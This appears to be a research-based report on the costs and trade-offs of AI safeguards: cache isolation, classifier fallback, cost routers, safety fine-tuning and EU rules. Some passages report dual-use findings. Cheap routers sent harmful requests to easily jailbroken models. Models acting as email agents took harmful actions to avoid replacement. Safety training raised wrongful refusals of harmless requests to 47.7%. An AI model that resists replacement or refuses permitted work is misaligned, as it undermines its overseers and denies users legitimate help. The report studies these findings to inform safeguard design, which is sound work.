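Many customers send identical text, so one cache for everyone would save the most computing. But a service answers faster when the opening of a request is already cached, and that speed can reveal that someone else recently sent the same text, which might be a medical question or a confidential document. Sun and Xiao (2026) report in *Isonomy* that an audit found sharing between users on 7 of 17 commercial services, and that providers then restricted it. Anthropic now separates caches by organisation, and on most platforms by workspace within each organisation.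 OpenAI separates them by organisation and Google Cloud by project.

This isolation is a safeguard, and the lost reuse is its overhead. Sun and Xiao measured that overhead on two copies of an eight-billion-parameter model. Isolation by account kept 94.5% of the throughput of a fully shared cache when customers mostly repeated their own text, and 80.2% when they drew on common documents. The latter means about 25% more computing per request. The test stopped at the first token, so the percentage increase for a complete answer would be smaller. Yan and Zhang found that isolation raised ordinary users' median wait for the first token by roughly 45% on a 14-billion-parameter model under moderate load. Both teams were proposing alternatives to isolation and may have chosen conditions that make its overhead look large.

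The alternative in *Isonomy* is to share the cache but hold back each answer until it would have been ready without sharing. This kept about 98% of the throughput, but the customer waits and pays as if nobody else had sent the text. In *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026), the same researchers prove that this is unavoidable, because any benefit a customer can see from text that others wrote also reveals something about them. Preventing all leaks therefore means that only the provider keeps the saving.

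An operator whose customers share one account may want to separate their caches too. OpenAI offers a cache key for this purpose, and Google Cloud advises limiting cached data to each user's session. But with separate keys, the safety text is cached separately for each customer, even when it is the same for everyone. With 100,000 customers sending ten requests a day each, the daily cost would rise from $2,000 to about $20,700 with a 30-minute cache, or $10,000 with a 12-hour one.

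### Who gains

Customers who often repeat the same prompt pay far less for the same safety text than occasional users. The next table applies the random-arrival formula to the 2,000-token instruction on GPT-6 Astra, assuming the cache breakpoint is placed correctly.

| Requests a day | Cost per request, 30-minute cache | Cost per request, cheapest setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.0245 | $0.0200 (no caching) |
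| 10 | $0.0207 | $0.0100 (12-hour cache) |
| 100 | $0.0049 | $0.0029 (12-hour cache) |
| 1,000 | $0.0020 | $0.0020 (30-minute cache) |

Even with the best settings, the smallest customer pays ten times as much per request as the largest. On Fable 5.2, where cache reads are cheaper still, the smallest pays 40 times as much. Customers who reserve capacity in advance can pay even less, because Microsoft discounts their cached tokens by up to 100%. The saving depends on the account's total volume, so someone who asks one question a month through a busy application still benefits from its cache if the operator passes the saving on.

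The price difference only partly reflects real costs. Infrequent requests do make the provider process the text again. But OpenAI promises the read price for the lifetime of a cache entry even if its machines don't reuse the stored work, so it sometimes bears the cost of reprocessing.

The smallest customer, sending one request a day, loses only about $6.60 a year. The effect on incentives may matter more. With a 200-token question and a 500-token answer, the safety text makes up 43% of the bill for a customer who can't use the cache and 7% for one who always can. A small firm therefore has a much stronger reason to shorten its safety rules or drop them. A provider could remove that reason by putting the same safety text in front of every customer's prompt and storing it once. Finding the text in the cache would reveal nothing about anyone, since every request would contain it.

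## Sending flagged requests to a different model

When a safeguard flags a request, the service can refuse it, pass it to a less capable model, or pass it to a slower model that reasons at length before answering.

In this example, the request from the owner of the defaced website has 2,000 input tokens, and Fable 5.2 would answer it in 500 tokens. The usual fallbacks for that model are Claude Opus 5 and the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic charges $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for either. For the third option, we assume that a model with Fable's prices writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning first, at 50 tokens a second.

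| Response | Token bill | Added wait | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer, no flag | 3.6 cents | None | Nobody |
| Refusal before any output | Nothing or 1.6 cents, depending on the topic | No answer arrives | The flagged user |
| Less capable model | 2.25 cents, plus any charge for the refusal | The failed attempt | The flagged user, through a weaker answer |
| Slower model that reasons | 15.6 cents | 60 seconds | Whoever pays for the tokens, and the user who waits |

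It makes sense to send a flagged request to a weaker model when the danger comes from the model's ability, as with writing new attack software, and to a reasoning model when the danger comes from a careless answer, such as one to someone in distress.

Fallback also lets a provider flag more requests. If refusing a harmless request costs the user $2 on average, and a weaker model's answer keeps 80% of the value, diverting the request costs 40 cents. The provider could then flag five times as many harmless requests for the same total loss. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that Anthropic made the launch safeguards deliberately conservative, with fallback on all biology and cybersecurity topics, so that it could release the model sooner for everything else. Fallback reduces the loss from each false positive, but it may not reduce users'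 total loss if providers flag more requests.

### Anthropic's fallback system, step by step

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its only fallback was Opus 4.8. The steps below come from Anthropic's later documentation, which gives billing rules as of September 2026, and from a help page that also covers Fable 5.2.

A classifier stops the flagged request and usually assigns it a category. Anthropic still sends offensive hacking requests to Opus 4.8, but biology requests and a narrow set of requests about building advanced AI now go to Opus 5. Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning are not sent to a fallback model. A fallback model has its own safeguards, so it may also refuse the request.

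When a request is flagged, the service checks whether fallback to another model is on. In Anthropic's own apps, it is on by default, and users see a notice when the model switches. If a user has turned fallback off, the conversation pauses, and the user can edit the message or choose another model. Developers whose software calls the model through the API have to request fallback each time. They can accept Anthropic's recommended model or choose up to three models for the service to try in order.

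If the classifier declines a request before the first model produces any output, the user sees only the second model's answer. The time to first byte (the wait until any of the response arrives) still includes the failed attempt. For example, if the classifier takes half a second to decline and the second model takes one second to start, the user waits a second and a half.

If the classifier acts partway through a streamed answer, the user keeps the text that has already arrived and Opus continues from it. Opus receives only that text, not Fable's reasoning or unfinished tool calls. Without streaming, the service discards the partial answer and Opus starts again without it, so the developer pays for text that the user never receives.

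**Both attempts count against rate limits.** These limits cap how much a customer can send to each model in a given period. A refused request counts toward the Fable limit even if it costs nothing, and the retry counts toward the Opus limit. Only a classifier's refusal triggers fallback, so the system does not help when Fable is overloaded.

**Later messages stay with the second model.** Anthropic calls this sticky routing. For about an hour, later requests in the conversation go straight to the model that answered, provided they have fallback turned on. Anthropic recognises the conversation by storing a short code computed from its opening, not the messages themselves. If a 20-turn conversation falls back on its second turn, sticky routing can avoid 18 more failed attempts.

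The drawback is that harmless follow-up questions also go to the weaker model. In the apps, the switch lasts until the user changes the model back. If the site owner asks about the break-in and then spends half an hour rewriting her home page in the same chat, Opus does all of that work. An estimate of the loss from a false positive should therefore count the whole conversation, not just the flagged message.

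### Why a change of model loses the cache

Suppose a conversation has 100,000 tokens, all cached on Fable 5.1, when a classifier flags the next message and the request goes to Opus 5. Models cannot share a cache, so Opus has to process the whole conversation again and write its own cache. The table uses Anthropic's published prices for both models.

| How the customer pays for the 100,000 tokens | Multiple of input price | Price per million | Cost |
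|---|---|---|---|
| Read from Fable 5.1's cache, with no refusal | 0.025 | $0.25 | $0.025 |
| Write to Opus 5's five-minute cache | 1.25 | $6.25 | $0.625 |
| Write to Opus 5's one-hour cache | 2 | $10 | $1.00 |
| Read from Opus 5's cache | 0.1 | $0.50 | $0.05 |

Without an adjustment, the customer would pay $0.625 because Anthropic's own classifier flagged the request. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a remedy in which the refusal carries a one-time code that the developer's software sends back with the retry. Anthropic then bills the retry as if the conversation had been on Opus all along, which reduces the $0.625 to $0.05. Anthropic's automatic fallback and software libraries apply the credit themselves, so only developers who write their own retry code have to handle it.

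Even with the credit, a long conversation can cost more on the weaker model. Output from Opus 5 costs half as much as output from Fable 5.1, but reading cached text costs twice as much. With 100,000 cached tokens, and ignoring the new question, a turn costs more on Opus unless the answer is longer than 1,000 tokens. Switching back can cost even more. If Fable's cache has expired by then, writing the conversation to it again costs $1.25, which the credit doesn't cover because it applies only to moves to a permitted fallback model.

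Customers pay the full price of the new cache in several cases:

- The refusal came from Claude Haiku 5.5, or from a batch, a group of requests that a customer submits together for later processing.
- The retry arrives more than five minutes after the refusal, comes from another workspace or goes to a model that is not a permitted fallback.
- The retry changes the prompt. Removing the first model's reasoning from earlier turns is enough to lose the credit.
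- The model had already used a tool such as web search on Anthropic's servers, and the developer required a fixed output format. The credit may then be unusable, and a retry without it runs and bills the tool again.

A further exception applies on Amazon's cloud service, where a refusal carries no code if the original request read nothing from a cache, according to AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)*. If the model refuses partway through answering a customer's first question about a long document, the customer may therefore pay to write the document to two caches.

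### OpenAI's versions

OpenAI has tried both slower and weaker models for flagged requests. The *GPT-5 system card* describes a router, a program that chose either a fast model or a reasoning model to answer each request. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that OpenAI would also send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI's tests had shown that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

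According to Nick Turley, then head of ChatGPT, the system judged each message separately and switched back afterwards, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). A false positive therefore affected only one answer.

In December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* gives two likely reasons. The router had raised reasoning-model use among free users from under 1% to 7%, which was expensive. According to a source, it had also reduced the number of daily users, because reasoning could take minutes. The change also ended the distress routing. OpenAI justified this by saying that its new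 fast model scored better on safety benchmarks.

Free users pay nothing per message, so OpenAI paid for the extra reasoning used on their requests. People on the more expensive plans kept the router. Most of the extra cost probably came from ordinary hard questions rather than conversations about distress, so OpenAI might have been able to keep the safety routing for everyone at a much lower cost.

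OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that when its monitors suspected hacking, they first sent high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead holds some requests for an additional automated check and continues the answer if it passes. A user who doesn't want to wait may get the option to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. However, after a lot of activity that looks risky, the extra checks can run on every request from the account, even those unrelated to security or biology.

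API customers can face a harsher response. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that their requests may return errors and that they can temporarily lose access over suspicious traffic. If a business has not given each end user a separate identifier, OpenAI may cut off the whole organisation because of one person's requests.

Long-running agents can also lose work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes monitors that check for unauthorised actions by the model. When a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops. Stopping an agent in its third hour could waste far more computing than refusing a chat message.

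### Signs that fallback is failing

A drop in answer quality is the hardest problem to notice, because the user still gets an answer. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry rather than in the answer. People testing Fable 5 had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task. A business can also credit answers to the wrong model if it records the model it requested instead of the one that answered. It should track how many answers come from the fallback model and how often users redo or abandon that work.

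Repeated refusals in the same conversation are another sign that requests are missing the fallback setting. Resending a refused request to the same model usually fails because the text that triggered the classifier is still there. Bricken and colleagues warn that retry buttons and similar features often build their own requests and leave out the setting. The problem is greater with agents because one turn can involve several helper agents, each of which needs its own setting and can be refused separately.

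If the fallback model is overloaded, Anthropic returns the original refusal and names a model to try directly. Anthropic advises customers to set the fallback model's rate limits according to the number of refusals they expect, but that number is too low because of sticky routing. Suppose a business starts 100 ten-turn conversations a minute and 2% of them fall back on the second turn. The business gets two refusals a minute, but Opus has to answer 18 requests a minute because it handles the last nine turns of each flagged conversation.

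Sticky routing also complicates the alarm that Anthropic recommends, which compares the number of refusals with the number of answers from the fallback model. In the same example, with two refusals a minute, Opus could fail to answer half of the refused requests and still produce nine answers a minute. The alarm works only if the business excludes Opus's answers to requests that sticky routing sent straight to it.

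### When a router is built to save money

Many services use routers to cut costs, sending easy requests to cheap models and hard ones to expensive models. *IPR* (2025) describes a typical rule, which picks the cheapest model whose predicted answer quality is within a margin, set by the user, of the best available. This rule saves money on most requests, but it has no separate term for safety, so it can send a dangerous request to a cheap model if the request is easy to answer.

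*How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) tested routers that chose between GPT-4o and Mistral-7B, a small model that is easy to trick into harmful answers. The routers sent most of a set of harmful requests to Mistral, which made attacks succeed more often. Both models are now old, and the effect would be smaller if the cheap model refused as reliably as the expensive one.

Newer and broader evidence comes from *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which ran nearly 39,000 queries through 12 open-weight models. The models' rankings for usefulness and security differed sharply. An eight-billion-parameter model ranked first for security but ninth for usefulness, while a 27-billion-parameter model ranked ninth for security and fourth for usefulness. Small models are therefore not always less safe, but a router that selects only for usefulness cannot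 separate the safer ones from the rest.

The researchers scored routers on a scale where 0 matches random choice and 100 matches a perfect choice for every query. On security queries from unfamiliar sources, the existing routers scored between −15 and 20. The existing router that did best overall on familiar sources scored 0.3. The team's router, which predicts usefulness and security separately, scored between 46 and 50.

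These scores don't directly measure how many real attacks are avoided. "Security" in this test also covers stereotypes, fairness and ethical judgments. The ordinary questions came mostly from tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, so the results provide little evidence about harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as the site owner's.

### Adding safety to the router's objective

Zhang and colleagues choose the model, and a limit on the length of its answer, that give the highest value of

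(1 − μ) × [(1 − w) × U + w × S] − μ × C

Here U and S are the predicted usefulness and security of the answer, and C is its cost. The weight w is the estimated probability that the query concerns security, and the operator sets μ according to how much it cares about cost. Using the same w for every query lowered the overall score from 60.9 to 54.0 on familiar sources.

But U and S both run from 0 to 1, so the formula treats an unsafe answer as no worse than a wrong answer to a mathematics question. For rare but large harms, it is better to put everything in dollars and choose the model with the lowest value of

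c + (1 − q) × V + t × h × u × D

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c | Cost of running the model |
| q | Predicted quality of the answer, from 0 to 1 |
| V | Value of a perfect answer to the user |
| t | Chance that the request is dangerous |
| h | Share of dangerous requests that the model answers |
| u | How useful its answer is to an attacker, compared with the strongest model's |
| D | Expected loss when the strongest model answers a dangerous request |

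Suppose a cheap model costs 0.2 cents per request and answers 40% of dangerous requests, while a strong one costs 5 cents and answers 5%. If one answered dangerous request in ten million leads to a $1 trillion catastrophe, D, the expected harm per answered dangerous request, is $100,000. If both models would answer a question equally well and be equally useful to an attacker, the strong model is worth its extra cost when t, the probability that the request is dangerous, is above about 1.4 in a million. One request in a million was dangerous in the invented service described earlier, so even slight suspicion would justify using the strong model.

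The result reverses if the cheap model is only a tenth as useful to an attacker. Its h × u is then 0.04, against 0.05 for the strong model, so the cheap model is also safer. This explains how Anthropic can send hacking requests to a weaker model for safety while the router studies treat weaker models as a risk. A model's lack of ability protects people from harms that need great skill, but any model can help with harms such as writing threats, so protection from those depends on how reliably the model refuses.

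The weak point of both formulas is the estimate of danger. Zhang and colleagues' probe recognised 99.6% of security queries from familiar sources but only 74.2% from new ones, so the router treated about a quarter of the new ones as ordinary. An operator can limit the damage by removing any model that fails a minimum safety test from the pool, however cheap, and running the same safeguards on the rest. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) notes that existing routers assess each query in isolation, so they could miss a dangerous request spread over several harmless-looking messages.

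An operator should also check whether routing is safer than using one good model for every request. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, tested this on types of harm that the router had not seen in training. With 44 models to choose from, the router gave harmful answers 8.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for the best single model chosen from the training data and 0% for the best one chosen in hindsight. The fair comparison is with the model chosen from the training data, because no operator can choose in hindsight. Even by that comparison, routing usually brought little benefit. In 82% to 91% of the model pools tested, the router sent every request to the model that would have been chosen from the training data anyway.

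Using the safest model for every request means refusing more harmless ones. The least harmful of the 44 models refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model, so q has to include those refusals.

Routing can do even less for agents, because an attack may arrive in a web page or email after the router has chosen a model. Bhatti and Vaddina calculated that on the nearly solved AgentDojo tests, even a perfect router that chose before the attack arrived would reduce harm by at most two percentage points.

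## Fine-tuning: building safeguards into a model and checking modified models

Prompt caching makes safety instructions cheaper, but someone still pays for them on every request. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, can move the instructions into the model's weights, so the operator pays once for the training and leaves them out of later prompts. Fine-tuning can also turn a small model into an accurate classifier. But customers who fine-tune a model for their own purposes can accidentally weaken its refusals, so someone has to check the modified model.

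### When training pays for itself

Training the rules into a model pays for itself after N requests, where

N = F ÷ s

F is the one-time cost of the training and s is the saving per request. The 2,000-token safety instruction on GPT-6 Astra costs 2 cents per request without caching and 0.2 cents when the model reads it from the cache. Suppose training this instruction into the model would cost $200,000 and the fine-tuned model would have the same price per token.

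| | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Saving per request | 2 cents | 0.2 cents |
| Requests needed to recover $200,000 | 10 million | 100 million |
| Payback at a million requests a day | 10 days | 100 days |
| Payback at 100,000 requests a day | 100 days | 1,000 days |

Caching makes the payback period ten times as long because it already removes nine-tenths of the cost that training would save. The N requests also have to arrive before the operator changes the rules or replaces the model, since either change means paying much of F again, and few operators keep a model for 1,000 days.

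Computing need only be a very small part of F. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 safety examples in 10 to 15 minutes on eight GPUs, which would cost $4 to $6 at $3 per GPU-hour. Most of the money goes to people who prepare the examples, try different versions and test the results. In *Teaching Claude Why*, an account of Anthropic's safety training, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe working through many variants of the data as one of the most important parts of the job.

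Training can also make the model's answers worse, and that loss recurs on every request. If answers lose an average of a in value, the formula becomes N = F ÷ (s − a). For an answer worth 10 cents, a 2% loss is 0.2 cents. That cancels the whole saving for an operator who uses caching, so no amount of traffic would recover the $200,000. Without caching, the loss would have to reach 20% to cancel the saving.

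### Training the rules into the main model

One way to do this is context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a version developed at Microsoft Research. A "student" model answers a question without the safety prompt. A "teacher" model, which has the prompt, then calculates the probability it would have given each token of that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

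With Llama-3.1-8B as both teacher and student, accuracy on a safety test was 70.7% without the prompt, 75.3% with it, and 79.6% after training, again without the prompt. The test measured how well models recognise abusive text, so it is weak evidence of whether a model would refuse a determined attacker. The student was trained on examples from the same collections as the test questions, which probably explains why it beat a model given the rules in its prompt.

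*When Context Returns* (2026) found that putting the original prompt back often made a distilled model worse, even on questions it had answered correctly without the prompt. An operator who wants to keep the prompt as a second safeguard should therefore test the model with and without it before paying for the prompt as well.

Training rules into a model is most attractive when the rulebook is too long to send with every request. According to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), this was a motive for deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training reasoning models to recall the relevant policy and reason about it. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) argues that memorised rules are inflexible because rules differ between applications and change over time. It makes sense to train in the rules that rarely change and leave the rest in the prompt.

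### How well trained-in rules hold

Examples of good behaviour may not be enough to teach a rule. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI passed up a chance to act unethically, but its rate of misbehaviour in similar test scenarios fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers with extra instructions in the system prompt and removed the instructions before training. These answers more often discussed the ethics of the situation, and training on them cut the rate to about 3%.

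A collection in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas worked as well as the largest set of those transcripts, though it contained about 1/28 as much text. The model trained on the smaller collection also did better on a broader test of behaviour.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage before the usual fine-tuning that trains the model on documents discussing its rules and the reasons for them. In tests, the model acted as a company's email agent that discovers it may be replaced and can prevent this by causing harm. The rate of misaligned actions fell from 68% to 5% on one model and from 54% to 7% on another. Training based on deliberative alignment reached 48% and 14%, although it caught up on the second model with far more data.

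Later training can undo this kind of result. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a fictional shipping charter, then on examples of ship selection where following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, one model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%. The altered model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its rules would not have revealed the change.

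The same model also did not reliably follow rules that the documents covered but the later examples never demonstrated. It followed them 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that was not trained on the charter.

Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements survived later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. The two findings are compatible. Anthropic controls all of Claude's later training and can keep conflicting examples out, but a customer who fine-tunes a model on old sales conversations may include conflicting examples without noticing.

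### What safety training costs in reasoning ability

Researchers have found that safety training can make reasoning models worse at solving problems. The table shows results from three studies. Each used its own mix of reasoning tests, so the scores are comparable only within a study.

| Training | Reasoning accuracy before | After | Unsafe answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusals, 32B model (Huang and colleagues) | 63.4% | 32.5% | 60.4% | 0.8% |
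| Refusals with long reasoning, 32B model (Huang and colleagues) | 63.4% | 56.3% | 60.4% | 30.8% |
| Short refusals, 7B model (Xie and colleagues) | 57.8% | 18.5% | 55.1% | 1.2% |
| The same refusals, reworded by the model (Xie and colleagues) | 57.8% | 48.7% | 55.1% | 1.9% |
| Reinforcement learning that protects reasoning, 7B model (Sun and colleagues) | 65.5% | 64.8% | 48.3% | 1.0% |

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that safety training reduced a model's ability because the training text was unlike the model's own. They had the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them, and it kept far more of its ability.

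Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, changed the training procedure instead. At each step, they calculated the change in weights that would most improve safety, g_s, and the one that would most improve reasoning, g_r. When the two pulled in opposite directions, so that g_s · g_r was negative, they replaced g_s with

g_s − (g_s · g_r ÷ |g_r|²) × g_r

This removes the part of the safety change that works against reasoning and leaves the rest, so to a first approximation the safety step does not harm reasoning.

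The training also increased wrongful refusals, which reasoning scores don't measure. The model wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless questions chosen to resemble harmful ones before the training and 47.7% after it. Extra training on harmless lookalikes lowered this to 22.3%, but the share of safe answers to harmful prompts fell from 99.0% to 96.1%. The reasoning score of 64.8% appears to belong to the version that refused 47.7%, since the safety scores published with it match that version's exactly.

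Suppose one request in 1,000 on the invented service is a lookalike of this kind. If the refusal rate for these requests rose from 4.7% to 22.3%, the service would wrongly refuse about 176,000 more requests a year, losing roughly $350,000 at $2 each. Removing a cached safety instruction that costs 0.2 cents per request would save $2 million over a billion requests, so the training could still be worthwhile.

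Most of the loss of reasoning ability can probably be avoided. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) preserved most reasoning ability with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. But results vary widely between methods. Huang and colleagues saw a seven-point drop after training on a public collection of long-reasoning refusals, while *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) measured a drop of about 20% in accuracy with the same collection, even with reasoning examples mixed in. Most of these experiments added safety at the end to small open models, so they are weak evidence of what a large developer loses when it trains for safety and ability together.

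### Small classifiers in place of large prompted ones

An operator can also fine-tune a small model to do one screening job instead of sending each item to a large model with instructions. Gibson and Elmalaha, in *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, describe an example at Airbnb, where a classifier checks content against the company's policy on transparent pricing before publication. It runs thousands of times a minute and must answer within 200 milliseconds.

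Before fine-tuning, a version of Google's Gemma 4 with two billion effective parameters had an F1 of 56.3 out of 100 on 10,000 examples held back from training. After training on hundreds of thousands of Airbnb's own examples, it scored 90.2, level with the best commercial models. The fine-tuned model's median response time was 35 milliseconds, and its 99th percentile was about 85 milliseconds. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had medians of about 900 milliseconds and sometimes took several seconds.

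At Airbnb's volume and October 2026 list prices, the fine-tuned model cost about 1% as much to run as the two commercial models. A rented GPU costs the same whether it is busy or idle, so the commercial models were cheaper below roughly 15 to 30 requests a minute.

The 1% figure covers only serving. Suppose the GPU costs $48 a day, the same as the commercial price for 30 requests a minute, and that labelling, training and testing cost $300,000. At 3,000 requests a minute, the operator saves about $4,750 a day and recovers the $300,000 in nine weeks. At 60 requests a minute, it saves $48 a day and takes 17 years to do so.

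This is also one company's test of one policy, using its own tools. Few operators have hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, and real requests about biological weapons are too rare to supply them. The benchmark doesn't include results against people who study the classifier and try to get past it. Gibson and Elmalaha recommend a large model with a good prompt for tasks that have little traffic or change from week to week.

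A second company's experience suggests that fine-tuning may help more by improving a classifier than by shortening its prompt. In *SIRF*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) built an eight-billion-parameter model to find risky accounts on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform with about 100 relevant policies. They fine-tuned two copies on the same 40,989 examples, but first trained one on about 70 million tokens, mostly about the policies. With the threshold set so that 95% of flagged accounts were truly risky, the copy with the extra training caught 71.3% of risky accounts and the other caught 56.2%. Training on extra text about fraud that left out the policies brought no improvement.

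Even so, the team shortened the prompt by only 13%, and at the same strict setting the share caught fell to 66.9%. If the operator on GPT-6 Astra could remove only 13% of its safety instruction, it would need about 770 million requests to break even with caching, up from 100 million. Wu and colleagues also kept fast-changing decisions, such as how strict to be about each risk, out of the weights so that they could adjust these decisions without fully retraining the model.

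### When customers fine-tune a model themselves

Many businesses fine-tune a model to teach it their style or a specialised task. This can make the model much less safe, even when the training data contains nothing harmful. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open models using only harmless data. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least ten percentage points.

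Llama-3.1-8B answered 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. After training on 1,600 examples of ordinary instructions and answers, it answered between 34% and 59%, depending on the dataset and the run. After training on mathematics or medical exam questions, it answered at most 1.4%. Training on specialised tasks like these mostly left refusals intact in the other models too, although mathematics problems raised the rate of harmful answers by 23 to 35 percentage points in one of them.

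Skipping safety tests because the training data looks safe would be risky. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after training on the same collection of mathematics problems, including on the same Llama model. When Cao and colleagues repeated a run with the same model and data but a different random seed, the rate of harmful answers typically differed by five points, and once by 26. A recipe that has passed a safety test can therefore fail when it is run again.

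Refusals seem to weaken because harmless training disrupts the step that turns recognition of harm into a refusal. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues for this explanation, which would mean that the lost safety is recoverable. Results from Cao and colleagues support it. They trained probes on the activations of each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes missed at most 3% of harmful requests, even in models that answered most of them.

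But at the last token before the answer begins, the same method missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the models with weakened refusals. The probes still scored harmful requests higher than harmless ones, so a new threshold would fix most of the problem. A provider that kept the old threshold would miss these requests without seeing an error message.

Each modified model therefore needs at least three checks.

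| Check | Reason | Who can do it on a hosted model | Who can do it on a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation, including wrongful refusals | Refusals can weaken by a different amount in every run | Provider or customer | Whoever fine-tuned it |
| Probe calibration | The old threshold may miss harmful requests | Provider, which has the activations | Whoever fine-tuned it, if they use a probe |
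| Screening of the training data | A few conflicting examples can override a rule | Provider or customer | Whoever fine-tuned it |

Screening the fine-tuning data can't replace evaluating the modified model, because the data in Cao and colleagues' experiments contained nothing harmful to find. Separate classifiers that read only requests and answers need less checking, since fine-tuning the main model doesn't change them.

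### Who pays for the checks

A basic evaluation is cheap. Cao and colleagues tested each model on 576 requests, which would cost about $58 at an assumed 10 cents for each answer and verdict. Expert testing costs far more. The 1,736 hours that red-teamers spent on Anthropic's probe-led cascade would cost about $104,000 at $60 an hour. A platform that hosts 1,000 customised models could run the basic test on all of them for $58,000, but expert testing of all of them would cost $104 million. The platform would have to reserve the experts for the models with the most users or the most dangerous abilities.

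If a firm's customised model answers only 12,000 requests in its lifetime, a $600 review adds 5 cents to each one. That would double the cost of serving a request on the invented service.

On a hosted model, the provider can include the cost of checking a fine-tuned model in the customer's training fee or spread it over everyone who uses the platform. Charging the customer gives them a reason to consider whether they need a modified model. With an open-weight model, whoever fine-tunes it pays for the checks or skips them. If they skip them, the risk falls on the people who could be harmed by misuse.

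The European Union's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under its guidance, people who modify one of these models have very few duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a business that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, when it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Even then, it only has to document its changes and the new training data. *General-purpose AI models*, a summary by the law firm CMS, describes the underlying test as whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, with the one-third figure as a rule of thumb.

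If a business can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk, according to another law firm, Freshfields. The training that weakened Llama's refusals used far less. At 500 tokens per example, training an eight-billion-parameter model on 1,600 examples takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token, which is nearly a million times below the lower threshold. A rule based on the amount of computing therefore misses this kind of safety loss almost entirely, though a regulator could still argue that a particular change raised systemic risk, and the guidelines are not legally binding.

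The original provider has no such exemption for its own changes. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the threshold applies only to other businesses, and that a provider's later fine-tuning counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce dangers from the models' use, including when the weights are open, so they have a legal reason to check how customers' fine-tuning affects refusals. The general-purpose rules don't require this check for smaller models, so it happens only if someone chooses to pay for it.

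## Finding out who pays today

Whoever is first billed for a safeguard can often pass on part of the cost. Economists have a simple rule for how much. It is best known from the study of sales taxes but works for any cost a seller pays on each unit.

### The incidence rule

In a competitive market, buyers bear roughly this share of a per-unit cost:

εs / (εs + εd)

Here εd is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. εs is the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which sellers cut their output when the amount they keep per unit falls by 1%.

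The rule holds because purchases and output must still match after a safeguard adds a cost. Suppose the safeguard costs t per request and the price rises by x. Buyers cut back in proportion to εd × x. Sellers keep t − x less per request, so they cut back in proportion to εs × (t − x). Setting the two cutbacks equal gives x = t × εs / (εs + εd), so the side that finds it harder to cut back bears more of the cost.

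Light screening on the hypothetical service costs 0.05 cents in computing per request. If the supply elasticity εs is 3 and the demand elasticity εd is 1, buyers bear three-quarters of that. The price rises by 0.0375 cents and the provider absorbs the other 0.0125 cents, which comes to $375,000 for buyers and $125,000 for the provider over a billion requests. Charging a separate "safety fee" of 0.05 cents would not change this split, because competition would push the base price down by 0.0125 cents.

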